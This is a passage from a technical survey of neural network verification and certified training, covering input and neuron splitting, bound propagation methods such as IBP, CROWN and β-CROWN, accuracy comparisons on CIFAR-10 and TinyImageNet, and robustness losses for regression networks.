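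They tested the method on a small network with two inputs and five hidden tanh neurons. With 15 cells of radius 0.1, the verifier could not determine whether the output was safe. Halving the radius increased the number of cells to 60 and proved the output safe. They also modelled a robot arm with a network that predicts the position of the arm's end from its two joint angles. At a radius of 0.05, the result was inconclusive, although 5,000 random simulations found no unsafe output. Reducing the radius to 0.02 proved the output safe, including for joint angles outside the range of the training data.

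*Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models* (2018) combines a uniform grid over the input set with layer-by-layer interval bounds. In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018), the output set tightens steadily as the grid grows from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 cells. But a uniform grid also refines regions where the bound is already good enough.

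The simulation-guided method of Xiang and colleagues avoids much of this work. It first runs the network on random inputs and draws the smallest box around the outputs. Any box that contains the reachable set must also contain this sampled box. If the IBP bound of a cell lies inside the sampled box, refining that cell cannot shrink the final box, so the method does not split it. Otherwise, it cuts the cell in two and continues until the cells reach a minimum width.

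On the robot arm, with a minimum width of 0.01 and 1,000 simulations, this method needed 397 cells and 0.14 seconds, while a uniform grid needed 16,384 cells and 4.4 seconds to find the same output range. That range lay about two units inside the safe limits on every side, so a method that stopped once it proved safety could have used larger cells. The simulation-guided rule suits the harder task of finding a tight range when there is no fixed limit to check.

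*Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) changes the order in which the method refines cells. Its greedy rule always splits the cell whose bound extends furthest beyond the sampled outputs. That cell determines how far the overall bound extends, so each split can tighten it, which helps when computing time is short. The rule can also measure the distance from other shapes, such as the convex hull of the sampled outputs, or consider only a lower bound. An extended version starts at the input whose output is closest to the middle of the samples. It grows a box around that input while the output bound stays inside the box around the sampled outputs, then splits only the rest of the input set.

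With two seconds of computation on the robot arm, the greedy rules reduced the error of the simulation-guided method by 80 per cent when both used IBP. Replacing IBP with CROWN as well raised the reduction to 96 per cent, cutting the remaining error by a further factor of five. Everett and colleagues also compared the combinations on random networks, allowing each up to 100 bound computations. The table gives the average error over ten networks when the goal is a box around the outputs. Error means the extra size of the over-approximation relative to the true set.

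| Network | Bounds | No splitting | Simulation-guided | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, one hidden layer | IBP | 77.7 | 4.06 | 3.44 |
| 2 inputs, one hidden layer | CROWN | 3.29 | 0.012 | 0.053 |
| 2 inputs, many hidden layers | IBP | 8.2 × 10⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
| 2 inputs, many hidden layers | CROWN | 2.4 × 10⁵ | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 4 inputs, one hidden layer | IBP | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 4.4 × 10¹³ |
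| 4 inputs, one hidden layer | CROWN | 4.0 × 10⁹ | 817 | 552 |

On the smallest network, CROWN without splitting has a lower error than IBP with splitting. CROWN also gains far more from splitting. On the deep network, greedy splitting reduces CROWN's error by a factor of about two million and IBP's by only about thirty, which is consistent with linear bounds being exact for settled ReLUs. The greedy rule matters less than the choice between CROWN and IBP. With CROWN on the smallest network, its error is about four times that of the older order, although it does better when the goal is a convex hull. With four inputs, the error is still large after 100 computations.

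Tighter bounds can also change an agent's behaviour. In a simulated collision-avoidance task, Everett and colleagues used a network that estimates the value of each possible action. The moving agent chose the action with the best worst-case value, given a half-metre uncertainty in another agent's position. It took an overly cautious route with the looser bounds and reached its goal in nine seconds, whereas greedy splitting let it arrive in seven and still avoid the other agent.

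Splitting is more complicated in a closed loop (a controller together with the system it steers). A verifier that encloses the possible states in a new box at every step carries the unreachable corners of each box into the next step, and the excess can build up quickly. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, therefore split a box when they expect it to become too wide. Their method follows the box for a fraction of a control step, measures its growth and extrapolates to the end of the step. If the predicted width exceeds a limit the user has chosen, the method returns to the start of the step and halves every side, producing 2ᵈ boxes for a d-dimensional state.

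The method also saves computation by running CROWN only on the larger cells. Smaller cells reuse the linear functions of the cell they came from, which remain valid on every part of it. On a test system with two state variables, the method took 0.83 seconds and produced a final set with an area of 0.0075. Another method, which divided the starting set into 16 equal cells, took 3.1 seconds and produced an area of 0.010. Harapanahalli and colleagues describe this as a 33 per cent gain in accuracy in a quarter of the time. The two methods also bound the system's motion differently, so the splitting rule is not the only cause. The group's own earlier method, which splits the starting set uniformly, is a fairer comparison. It took 1.5 seconds and produced an area of 0.0090, so the gain from adaptive splitting was smaller but still clear.

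In the same comparison, a closed-loop version of the greedy rule took 2.2 seconds and returned an area of 0.088, much worse than the uniform grids. A rule that works well for a single network does not necessarily do so when errors accumulate over time. The width limit also needs careful tuning. On a vehicle model with four state variables, one setting made the final set 15 per cent smaller in 14 per cent less time than uniform splitting. A looser limit, with CROWN running on more cells, saved 38 per cent of the time but made the set 23 per cent larger.

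*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares cutting only the starting set with cutting later states as well. Both versions of the verifier produced 96 cells on two benchmark systems. Cutting later states as well made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times tighter, but took 25 and 15 per cent longer.

### Choosing which side to cut

Once the algorithm has chosen a cell, it picks one of the cell's sides and cuts it, usually in the middle. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side. This rule takes almost no computation and ensures that every side eventually shrinks, but it ignores how the network uses each input.

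A sensitivity rule multiplies the length of each side by the size of the output's gradient in that direction and cuts the side with the largest product. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) criticises both rules because neither length nor gradient is a good estimate of how much over-approximation error an input causes. To see the difference, add a second input to the running example:

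y = relu(x₁ + 1) − relu(x₁) + 10x₂

with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2. The true maximum is 21, and zonotope propagation gives an upper bound of 21.5. All the excess comes from x₁, because x₂ enters linearly. Suppose we want to prove y ≤ 21.2. Cutting x₁ at zero makes the bound exact on both halves and finishes the proof. Cutting x₂ leaves a bound of 21.5 on the half that contains x₂ = 2, however often we repeat it.

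The longest-side rule wastes one cut on x₂, whose range is twice as long as x₁'s, and the sensitivity rule wastes five. The sensitivity score for x₂ starts at 10 × 4 = 40 and halves with each cut, while the score for x₁ is at most 1 × 2 = 2. The rule in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation* depends only on how each input affects the undecided neurons. Here x₂ affects none of them, so the rule cuts x₁ immediately.

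Bunel and colleagues instead try cutting every side. They compute a quick bound for both halves of each cut and choose the cut whose worse half has the best bound. This also selects x₁ in the example. They tested the rule on 188 properties of ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. Their verifier solved 98.4 per cent of the properties within an hour each, while Reluplex, an earlier verifier that splits on neurons, solved 79.3 per cent within two hours each. Part of this difference comes from better bounds and part from the splitting rule, since the same verifier did clearly worse when it always cut the longest side.

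Trying every side requires computing two quick bounds per input dimension, which is 10 for an ACAS Xu network and 1,568 for a digit image. It also evaluates only one cut at a time, and two cuts may be necessary before the bound improves at all. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) includes a method that chooses most cuts by estimated improvement but splits the longest side at regular intervals. This ensures that no side is left unsplit forever, which the convergence guarantee requires.

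### Fixing the sign of a neuron instead

A verifier can also split the problem inside the network. It picks an undecided ReLU with input z and creates one subproblem in which z ≤ 0 and another in which z ≥ 0. The ReLU is linear in each subproblem, so it no longer needs an approximation. Every input belongs to at least one of the two subproblems, so the soundness argument still holds.

In the one-input example, fixing the sign of the second neuron is the same as cutting the cell at x = 0. With more inputs the two kinds of split differ, because an input cut always runs parallel to the sides of the cell, while the boundary z = 0 may run diagonally. Suppose a neuron receives the sum of 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1. Fixing its sign directly takes one split. To settle the sign by cutting inputs, the verifier has to raise the smallest possible sum from −784 to at least zero, or lower the largest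 from 784 to at most zero. Halving one input's range moves either limit by at most 1, so this takes at least 784 cuts.

For this reason *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes input splitting as intractable for image classifiers and reports that splitting on ReLUs scales better. Splitting on ReLUs can still produce exponentially many subproblems, because a network with N ReLUs can have up to 2ᴺ combinations of signs, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers usually avoid most of these combinations because fixing the sign of one neuron often lets the bounds determine the signs of others, and because they can discard a subproblem as soon as its bound proves the property.

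The number of sign combinations is finite. Once the verifier has fixed every sign, the network is a single affine function, and a linear program can decide the property exactly. Input splitting with IBP is not guaranteed to settle the property after finitely many splits, as the attempt to prove y ≤ 1 showed. For tanh, a verifier can still cut the range of z in two, but the function is not linear on either part.

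When a network has few inputs, splitting the input set often works at least as well as splitting on neurons. It tightens the bounds on neurons in every layer, whereas splitting on a neuron may leave the bounds in earlier layers unchanged. Bunel and colleagues found little difference between the two approaches on the ACAS Xu networks when they used simple rules to choose each split. On shallow six-input networks that predict vehicle collisions, their simple neuron-splitting version was much slower than the other verifiers.

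For larger networks, they developed a rule that estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound. A single backward pass through the network scores every undecided neuron. Computing the bounds was still slow. On a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, each linear program took more than two seconds, so the one-hour limit allowed fewer than 1,800.

Linear bound propagation is faster, but in its basic form it cannot use a condition such as z ≤ 0, because its bounds must hold at every point of the cell. Akinwande and colleagues describe the usual solution, β-CROWN, which bounds y − βz instead of y for some β ≥ 0. Wherever z ≤ 0, the term −βz is zero or positive, so an upper bound on y − βz is also an upper bound on y. For example, if y and z both equal x₁ + x₂, with each input between −1 and 1, the ordinary upper bound on y is 2. With β = 1, the two sums cancel and the bound is 0,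 which is the true maximum of y when z ≤ 0.

Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, and gradient descent can search for a good value. The leading complete verifiers now run this search on a graphics processor for many subproblems at once. The verifier of Akinwande and colleagues can split both states and neurons' ranges. It uses the gradient of the bound to estimate how much each possible split would help, then makes the split with the highest estimate.

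## Training classifiers against a bound, and what it costs in accuracy

At every step, certified training bounds the network's outputs over the perturbation ball of each training image, then adjusts the weights to improve that bound. The standard methods for image classifiers treat each ball as a single cell and leave any splitting to the verifier that checks the finished network.

### The certified loss

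Let m̲ⱼ be the computed lower bound on the margin against class j. The certified loss is the cross-entropy with these bounds in place of the margins:

certified loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m̲ⱼ))

With more than two classes, this upper bound can exceed the true worst-case loss even if every m̲ⱼ is exact. Suppose a ball held only two inputs, with margins of −1 and 1 against the two wrong classes at one input and 1 and −1 at the other. The true worst-case loss is ln(1 + e + e⁻¹), or about 1.41. The certified loss is ln(1 + 2e), or about 1.86, because it uses the worst margin against each class, −1 in both cases, even though no single input has both of those margins.

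With IBP, each margin bound is the centre of an interval minus its radius. Training can therefore lower the loss by raising the centre, which makes the classification more confident, or by reducing the radius. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) call the centre the accuracy term and the radius the robustness term. They argue that the two generally conflict, because a network has to ignore fine detail to keep its intervals narrow, and some of that detail helps it classify.

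At the start of training, the robustness term can overwhelm the accuracy term. Müller's group found that most affine layers in their networks widen the box by a factor of 10 to 100. If each affine layer widens it by a factor of only 10 and each ReLU layer halves it, a seven-layer network still turns an input radius of 2/255 into an output radius of more than 1,200. A network that gives all ten classes the same score for every image has a certified loss of only ln 10, or about 2.3. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the certified loss quickly by shrinking the weights until the scores barely depend on the image.

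### Growing the ball gradually

The usual remedy is to start with a small ball. At ε = 0 the ball contains only the image, and the certified loss equals the ordinary loss. Training begins with a few warm-up epochs (passes through the training data) on the ordinary loss, then raises ε from zero to its final value over a ramp-up period. In De Palma's experiments on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the warm-up takes one of the 160 epochs and the ramp-up takes 80. Early IBP training needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs. Later work shortened the ramp-up by starting from smaller random weights, which keep the first intervals narrow, and by adding a penalty that stabilises the bounds.

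A second remedy is to mix in the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image, with a weight κ between 0 and 1:

training loss = κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · certified loss

Gowal and colleagues lowered κ from 1 to 0.5 during the ramp-up. The final value of κ also sets the balance between clean and certified accuracy. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with different κ schedules. With κ at zero throughout, their method reached 46.0 per cent clean accuracy and 33.1 per cent certified accuracy. With κ lowered from 1 to 0.5, it reached 54.5 per cent clean accuracy and 30.5 per cent certified accuracy.

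### CROWN-IBP

The method in that experiment was CROWN-IBP, which Zhang's group designed to combine the speed of IBP with the tighter bounds of CROWN. One training step works as follows:

1. Run IBP forwards through the network. This gives limits for every hidden neuron and a first set of margin bounds, m̲(IBP).
2. Use these limits to find the undecided ReLUs, and enclose each of them between two lines, as CROWN does.
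3. Start at the output margins and substitute the lines backwards, layer by layer, until each margin has a lower bound that is a linear function of the pixels.
4. Minimise each linear function over the ball. This gives a second set of margin bounds, m̲(linear).
5. Combine the two sets as m̲ = (1 − β) m̲(IBP) + β m̲(linear), compute the certified loss from the result, add the clean loss with its weight κ, and update the weights.

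A weighted average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound, so the certified loss remains a guaranteed upper bound for any β from 0 to 1.

For ten classes, the single backward pass takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass, whereas full CROWN can take thousands of times as much.

During the ramp-up, β usually falls from 1 to 0. The linear bounds stabilize early training, when IBP is loosest, and training ends with IBP alone. Zhang and colleagues made one exception, keeping β at 1 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, because linear bounds work well when the ball is small. An automated search by Kaulen and colleagues in 2026 found similar settings, with a high final β at 2/255 and a value near zero at 8/255.

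CROWN-IBP bounds the whole ball in both passes, without splitting it. Splitting is impractical here because splitting the range of one pixel value barely tightens the bounds, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values split.

Some other perturbations are easier to cover with subsets. Müller and colleagues point to adversarial patches, where an attacker may repaint one small area of the image, and to geometric changes such as rotation. For these, the number of subsets needed is constant or grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

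### Why looser bounds often train better networks

Training with tighter bounds often doesn't give better results. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with five different bounds and measured how many test images they could then certify at ε = 0.3. The table lists these results, each bound's tightness on an ordinarily trained network, and whether the bound can jump when the weights change slightly.

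| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Certified after training (%) | Can the bound jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | no |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7 | yes |
| CROWN-IBP, with β kept at 1 | 2.15 | 75.4 | yes |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | 69.8 | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | yes |

Training with the loosest bound gave the best network. Jovanović's group prove that, with a perfect optimiser, a looser bound could not give a better result than one that is always at least as tight. The tighter bound would certify at least as many images with the looser bound's best weights, so its own best result cannot be worse.

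Symbolic intervals test this directly because they are provably tighter than IBP. They track a ReLU exactly when the sign of its input is fixed over the whole input region, and use intervals only for the other ReLUs. Training with them still gave a result three points lower than training with IBP, so gradient descent must have failed to find better weights.

Jovanović and colleagues blame the jumps and strong curvature described earlier, which make gradients unreliable. With symbolic intervals, for example, the bound jumps when a neuron's lower limit rises past zero, because the method switches from representing the neuron as a plain interval to representing it as an exact linear function. The zonotope bound has no jumps but is highly curved, and training with it produced the worst network of the five, so jumps cannot be the whole explanation.

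The evidence is a consistent pattern across bounds, but it does not isolate a cause. The group also modified existing bounds to remove one bad property at a time, though this often made another property worse.

Zhang's group had earlier offered a different explanation, that linear bounds over-regularise the network by making its weights too small. They trained a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3. With an older method based on linear bounds, the size of the weights in one layer stayed flat until about ε = 0.2, then began to shrink as the share of images the method could not certify started to climb. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and there was no such climb. The two explanations are compatible, since an optimiser that cannot follow a complicated loss may shrink the weights instead.

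Training also changes which bound is tighter. On a network trained with IBP for MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP failed to certify 10.7 per cent of the test images, while CROWN failed on 65.3 per cent. Training had produced weights that make IBP's bounds tight. A bound's tightness on an ordinarily trained network is therefore a poor guide to its tightness after training with that bound.

### SABR bounds a small box inside the ball

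IBP gives a loss that is easy to minimise but far too high. Müller and colleagues reduce it by shrinking the box that IBP propagates. Their method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), takes a ratio λ between 0 and 1 and sets the radius of the small box to τ = λε. It runs a PGD attack to find an input in the ball with a high loss, and centres the small box there. If the box would stick out of the ball, SABR moves it inwards until it fits. It then propagates the small box with IBP and computes the cross-entropy from the resulting margin bounds. At λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

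The training loss is no longer a guaranteed bound, because the worst input may lie outside the small box. For example, the network from the earlier sections, y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x), can represent the margin of a two-class network, with x between −1 and 1. An attack that starts at x = 0.5 stays there, because y equals 1 everywhere to the right of zero and so the gradient is zero. With λ = 0.25 the small box is [0.25, 0.75], and IBP gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin over that box, but the true minimum over the full range is 0, at x = −1.

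| Loss | Margin used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SABR, after the failed attack | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| True worst case | 0 | 0.69 |
| IBP over the whole ball | −1 | 1.31 |

A low SABR loss therefore proves nothing about the ball, and the certificates come only from the verifier's later check.

Shrinking the box narrows the output bounds more than proportionally. When a ReLU's input is well below zero, a narrow interval around it stays negative and the ReLU outputs zero, but a wide enough interval crosses zero and adds width to every later layer. Müller's group prove that the average output radius of a ReLU layer grows faster than its input radius when negative inputs are more common than positive ones, as they are in trained networks. Across whole networks, they observed roughly exponential growth.

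They also counted the ReLUs whose input sign IBP could not determine over the ball, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. These made up 65.5 per cent of ReLUs after adversarial training, 3.7 per cent after SABR with λ = 0.05 and 1.2 per cent after IBP training. SABR thus keeps most of what makes a network easy to verify. Its gradient was also closer in direction to the gradient of the ordinary loss, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 against 0.56 for IBP, so a step that improves robustness is less likely to harm clean accuracy.

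The gain depends on having a strong verifier. As Müller's group lowered λ, the share of images that IBP could certify fell quickly. The share that branch-and-bound could certify rose at first, because the networks were more accurate, and fell only at smaller values of λ. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR with its published settings for ε = 2/255, CROWN alone certified 46.3 per cent of the images, compared with the 62.8 per cent that Müller's group had reported with branch-and-bound. Part of SABR's gain therefore comes from splitting, but this splitting fixes the signs of neurons and takes place after training.

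### Later mixed losses

Other methods mix an attack with a bound more directly. MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

training loss = (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · certified loss

CC-IBP instead averages the margins and computes one loss from the result. If the margin at the attacked input is 0.3, the IBP bound is −0.6 and α = 0.5, MTL-IBP averages the losses 0.55 and 1.04 to get 0.80. CC-IBP averages the margins to −0.15, which gives a loss of 0.77. In both methods, raising α from 0 to 1 moves the loss continuously from adversarial training to certified training. De Palma calls losses with this property expressive.

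The best α depends strongly on the radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used 0.004 at ε = 2/255 and 0.5 at ε = 8/255. Even a weight of 0.004 has an effect, because the certified loss over a whole ball can be very large for a network with little regularisation.

Two recent methods add a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already been adversarially trained. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to minimise the CC-IBP loss and to match the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP with one that trains the new network to reproduce, on the attacked image, the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean one.

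The teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the margin between classes. If the teacher gives one class 90 per cent and another 5 per cent, the best margin between them is ln 18, or about 2.9. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such target and keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes their loss smoother.

### Accuracy on the image benchmarks

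The table compares recent results on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. Every network except SortNet is a seven-layer convolutional network with ReLUs. Kaulen's group lists two settings for each of the four methods it retuned, and the table uses the one with the higher certified accuracy.

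| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Results from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.2 / 1.2 | 78.2 / 0.0 | 47.2 / 17.4 | De Palma |
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 | Kaulen and colleagues |
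| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 | De Palma |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 | Melis and colleagues |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 | Melis and colleagues |

The certified figures for adversarial training cover only the first 500 test images. On TinyImageNet, these images seem easier than average, since CC-Dist certifies 32.6 per cent of them but only 27.9 per cent of the full set.

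Ordinarily trained convolutional networks commonly exceed 90 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but have almost no certified accuracy at these radii. Training a network to be robust to attacks lowers clean accuracy to about 88 per cent at ε = 2/255 and 78 per cent at 8/255. Making that robustness provable lowers it further, to about 80 and 55 per cent, and at the larger radius this second drop is bigger than the first.

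Over seven years, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has also risen more at ε = 2/255 (eleven points) than at 8/255 (less than three). In 2019, CROWN-IBP certified 54.0 per cent of images at the smaller radius and 33.1 per cent at the larger. SABR raised these figures to 62.8 and 35.1 per cent in 2022, and the best ReLU networks in the table now reach 65.1 and 35.8 per cent.

### Explaining the lost accuracy

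Over-regularisation explains much of the accuracy lost at small radii. Some of IBP's strong regularisation harms the network without making it easier to certify, so relaxing it can raise both clean and certified accuracy. In Kaulen's results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, replacing IBP by SABR raises clean accuracy by 11 points and certified accuracy by 8. When Melis and colleagues lowered α in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose, and certified accuracy rose with it at first before dropping sharply.

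This explanation accounts for much less at ε = 8/255, where SABR has four points more clean accuracy than IBP and slightly less certified accuracy. The best values of α are also much larger, so these networks seem to need most of the regularization that IBP provides.

A second explanation is that networks with tight intervals can represent too few functions. For example, a network that comes close to the sign conditions under which IBP is exact gives up much of its flexibility. One theoretical objection comes from a proof by Baader and colleagues, cited by Jovanović and colleagues, that for any continuous function, some network approximates it as closely as desired and can be certified with IBP. But the proof only shows that such a network exists. It doesn't guarantee that a seven-layer network is large enough, or that gradient descent will find the right weights.

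Experiments with network size give this explanation some support. Müller's group found that narrower networks suffer more from over-regularisation, and Kaulen's group got very strong results from a wider version of the standard network. Some networks of standard width were still among the best, although the verifier's short time limit may have favoured smaller networks.

SortNet gives a stronger reason to suspect the combination of ReLU networks and interval bounds. Its architecture guarantees that no score can change by more than the largest change in any input value, so a margin above 2ε at the image itself proves robustness without propagating a bound. At ε = 8/255, SortNet certifies 40.4 per cent of the images, nearly five points more than the best ReLU network in the table. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. However, SortNet does much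 worse than the newer methods on the other two benchmarks, so its architecture also has drawbacks.

The third explanation, that the classes overlap, cannot explain the further drop in clean accuracy from 78 per cent with adversarial training at this radius to 55 per cent, because overlap would also limit adversarial training. Overlap is also rare. No classifier can be robust at both a cat image and a dog image if the balls around them share a point. But two balls of radius 8/255 share a point only if the images differ by at most 16 brightness steps in every colour value of every pixel, and photographs of different objects are almost never that close.

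A weaker version of the idea is more plausible. Some details that help identify an object are so faint that a perturbation can erase them, so a robust network has to do without them even when the balls are far apart. This probably explains part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. It also fits the results on MNIST, where thick dark and light strokes survive large changes. At ε = 0.3, almost ten times the larger CIFAR-10 radius, AD-CERT has 98.9 per cent clean and 94.0 per cent certified accuracy. Its adversarially trained teacher has 99.4 per cent clean accuracy, so making the network provably robust lowers clean accuracy by about half a point.

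### How far the comparisons can be trusted

All these explanations rely on differences between published results, which Kaulen and colleagues argue are often misleading. Each method offers a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, but researchers usually publish one setting per method. Two methods with similar trade-offs can then appear to differ only because researchers published different settings. Some researchers also tune their own method more thoroughly than the older ones they compare it with.

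Kaulen's group instead gave IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP the same budget of 300 training runs per benchmark. An automatic search tuned all the settings together, including the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up, κ, and the radius used in training. For each method they kept the Pareto front, the networks that no other network in the search beat on one accuracy without doing worse on the other.

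Tuning alone changed some results by more than a new method usually does. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that had already retuned the older methods, gives CROWN-IBP 67.6 per cent clean and 57.1 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The new search found a setting that raised these to 76.3 and 60.9 per cent. One reason is that later work had dropped the gradual shift from clean to certified loss, which the search showed to be important. At ε = 8/255, all four methods contributed networks to the combined front, and IBP and CROWN-IBP had the best certified accuracy among the networks with high clean accuracy.

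The two teacher-based methods, CC-Dist and AD-CERT, show the same problem. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own code at ε = 2/255 and certified 59.8 per cent of the images, against 65.2 per cent for AD-CERT in the same comparison. De Palma had reported 64.6 per cent for CC-Dist. The two CC-Dist results differ by 4.8 points, nearly as much as the 5.4-point gap Melis and colleagues found between the methods. They acknowledge that more tuning, including of the teacher, might narrow that gap.

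Many claimed improvements are also no larger than the variation between training runs. When Kaulen's group repeated training with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points. In its own comparison, AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet averages 0.37 points above the best earlier result for ReLU networks. The retuned MTL-IBP then certified 2.5 points more than AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, with almost the same clean accuracy. De Palma's repeated runs give firmer evidence for a small gain. Over six runs at ε = 2/255, CC-Dist certified 64.4 per cent on average and CC-IBP 63.5 per cent, and the confidence intervals do not overlap, although they do at ε = 8/255.

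The new search has weaknesses too. For comparability, its main results use settings tuned on the test set, and each candidate was trained only once, so some networks probably reached the fronts by luck. These problems make the exact ranking of the recent methods unreliable, but they are too small to account for the loss of accuracy from certified training. At ε = 8/255, the highest clean accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues list for any of their retuned networks is 56.1 per cent, 22 points below that of De Palma's adversarially trained network.

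## Training regression networks to keep their outputs close together

A regression network predicts a quantity, such as the age of a shellfish from its size and weight. It has no classes, so training can't widen a margin between them. The bounding methods work as before, but someone has to decide how far an output may move before the network counts as unreliable.

### Choosing a tolerance

One can limit either the error, which is the distance between the output and a known target t, or the width of the reachable set, which needs no target. A limit on the width also limits the error. The outputs f(x) and f(x′) both lie in the reachable set, so if its width is at most w, then

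|f(x′) − t| ≤ |f(x) − t| + w

Both choices have a difficulty that classification mostly avoids. In regression, a small change to the input usually changes the correct output, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a cat still belongs to the class "cat". Suppose that five independent inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the target is their sum divided by √5, which also has variance 1. If each input varies over an interval of width 2ε, the output of a network that computes this target exactly varies over an interval of width √5 · 2ε, about 2.24 times as wide. Kopetzki and Günnemann call a model robust only if its outputs spread no wider than its inputs, so this network is not robust by their definition, even though it makes no errors.

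A network that gives the same output for every input passes the test at every radius but is useless. If the targets have mean 0 and variance 1, the best constant prediction is 0, which has a mean squared error of 1.

The same problem affects certificates that do not use reachable sets. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, add random Gaussian noise to the input many times, average the network's outputs and bound how far this average can move. If the noise has standard deviation s and the outputs have variance v, the average moves by at most δ for every perturbation of Euclidean length up to

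s √ln(1 + δ²/v)

A constant network has v = 0, so its certified radius is infinite. Robustness figures for regression therefore mean little without the prediction error.

### Turning an output interval into a loss

Suppose that a bounding method gives the interval [l, u] for a single output, with centre c and radius r. The squared error is largest at whichever end lies further from the target, so over the whole ball it is at most

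max{(l − t)², (u − t)²} = (|c − t| + r)² = (c − t)² + 2r|c − t| + r²

The first term is the ordinary squared error at the centre, and the other two grow with the radius. This worst-case error is exact if the interval is exact. With several outputs, one can add their worst-case errors, but the total may be too high because different outputs may have their worst errors at different inputs.

The example from the earlier sections, y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x) with x between −1 and 1, has a true output range of [0, 1]. If the target is 1, the worst squared error is 1. The IBP interval [−1, 2] gives a bound of 4. The zonotope interval [0, 1.5] is also too wide, but it gives the correct value of 1 because the extra part, from 1 to 1.5, is at most 0.5 from the target.

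Kopetzki and Günnemann use a simpler loss, and so do the set-based methods described below:

training loss = prediction error + λ · size of the output set

A small example shows how this differs from the worst-case error. The data are two points, x = −1 with target −2 and x = 1 with target 2, and the network is f(x) = ax with ε = 0.1. A slope of a = 2 fits both points exactly, and the output width is 0.2a. The table gives the slope that minimises each loss, using half the squared error as the prediction error.

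| Loss | Best slope |
|---|---|
| Prediction error alone | 2 |
| Plus the output width, λ = 1 | 1.8 |
| Plus the output width, λ = 10 | 0 |
| Plus only the width in excess of the input width, λ = 10 | 1 |
| Worst-case squared error | 2 |

A penalty on the full output width always flattens the function, and a large enough λ makes it constant. If the penalty applies only to the excess over the input width, the flattening stops at slope 1. Minimizing the worst-case error instead preserves the exact fit. For a slope a between 0 and 2, the largest error is 2 − a + 0.1a, which falls as a rises to 2. The constant function is best only when ε exceeds 1 and the balls around the two points overlap.

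This advantage depends on a tight bound. If the computed output radius is more than ten times the true one, minimising the computed worst-case error at ε = 0.1 also produces the constant function. IBP bounds on deep networks can easily be that loose before training.

### Splitting at the activations

Kopetzki and Günnemann reduce the looseness by splitting. They compute an over-approximation (RsO) and an under-approximation (RsU) of the reachable set. Both start from a single zonotope of inputs and apply each affine layer exactly, as ordinary zonotope propagation does.

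The difference comes at the ReLU layers, where RsO splits the zonotope if the sign of a neuron's input is undecided. The input is negative in one part and positive in the other. With k undecided neurons there can be 2ᵏ parts, one for each combination of signs. A part of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope itself, so RsO encloses each part in a smaller zonotope than the original. To do this, it shortens some of the original generators without changing their directions, and shifts the centre. It then sets the neurons that are negative in that part to zero.

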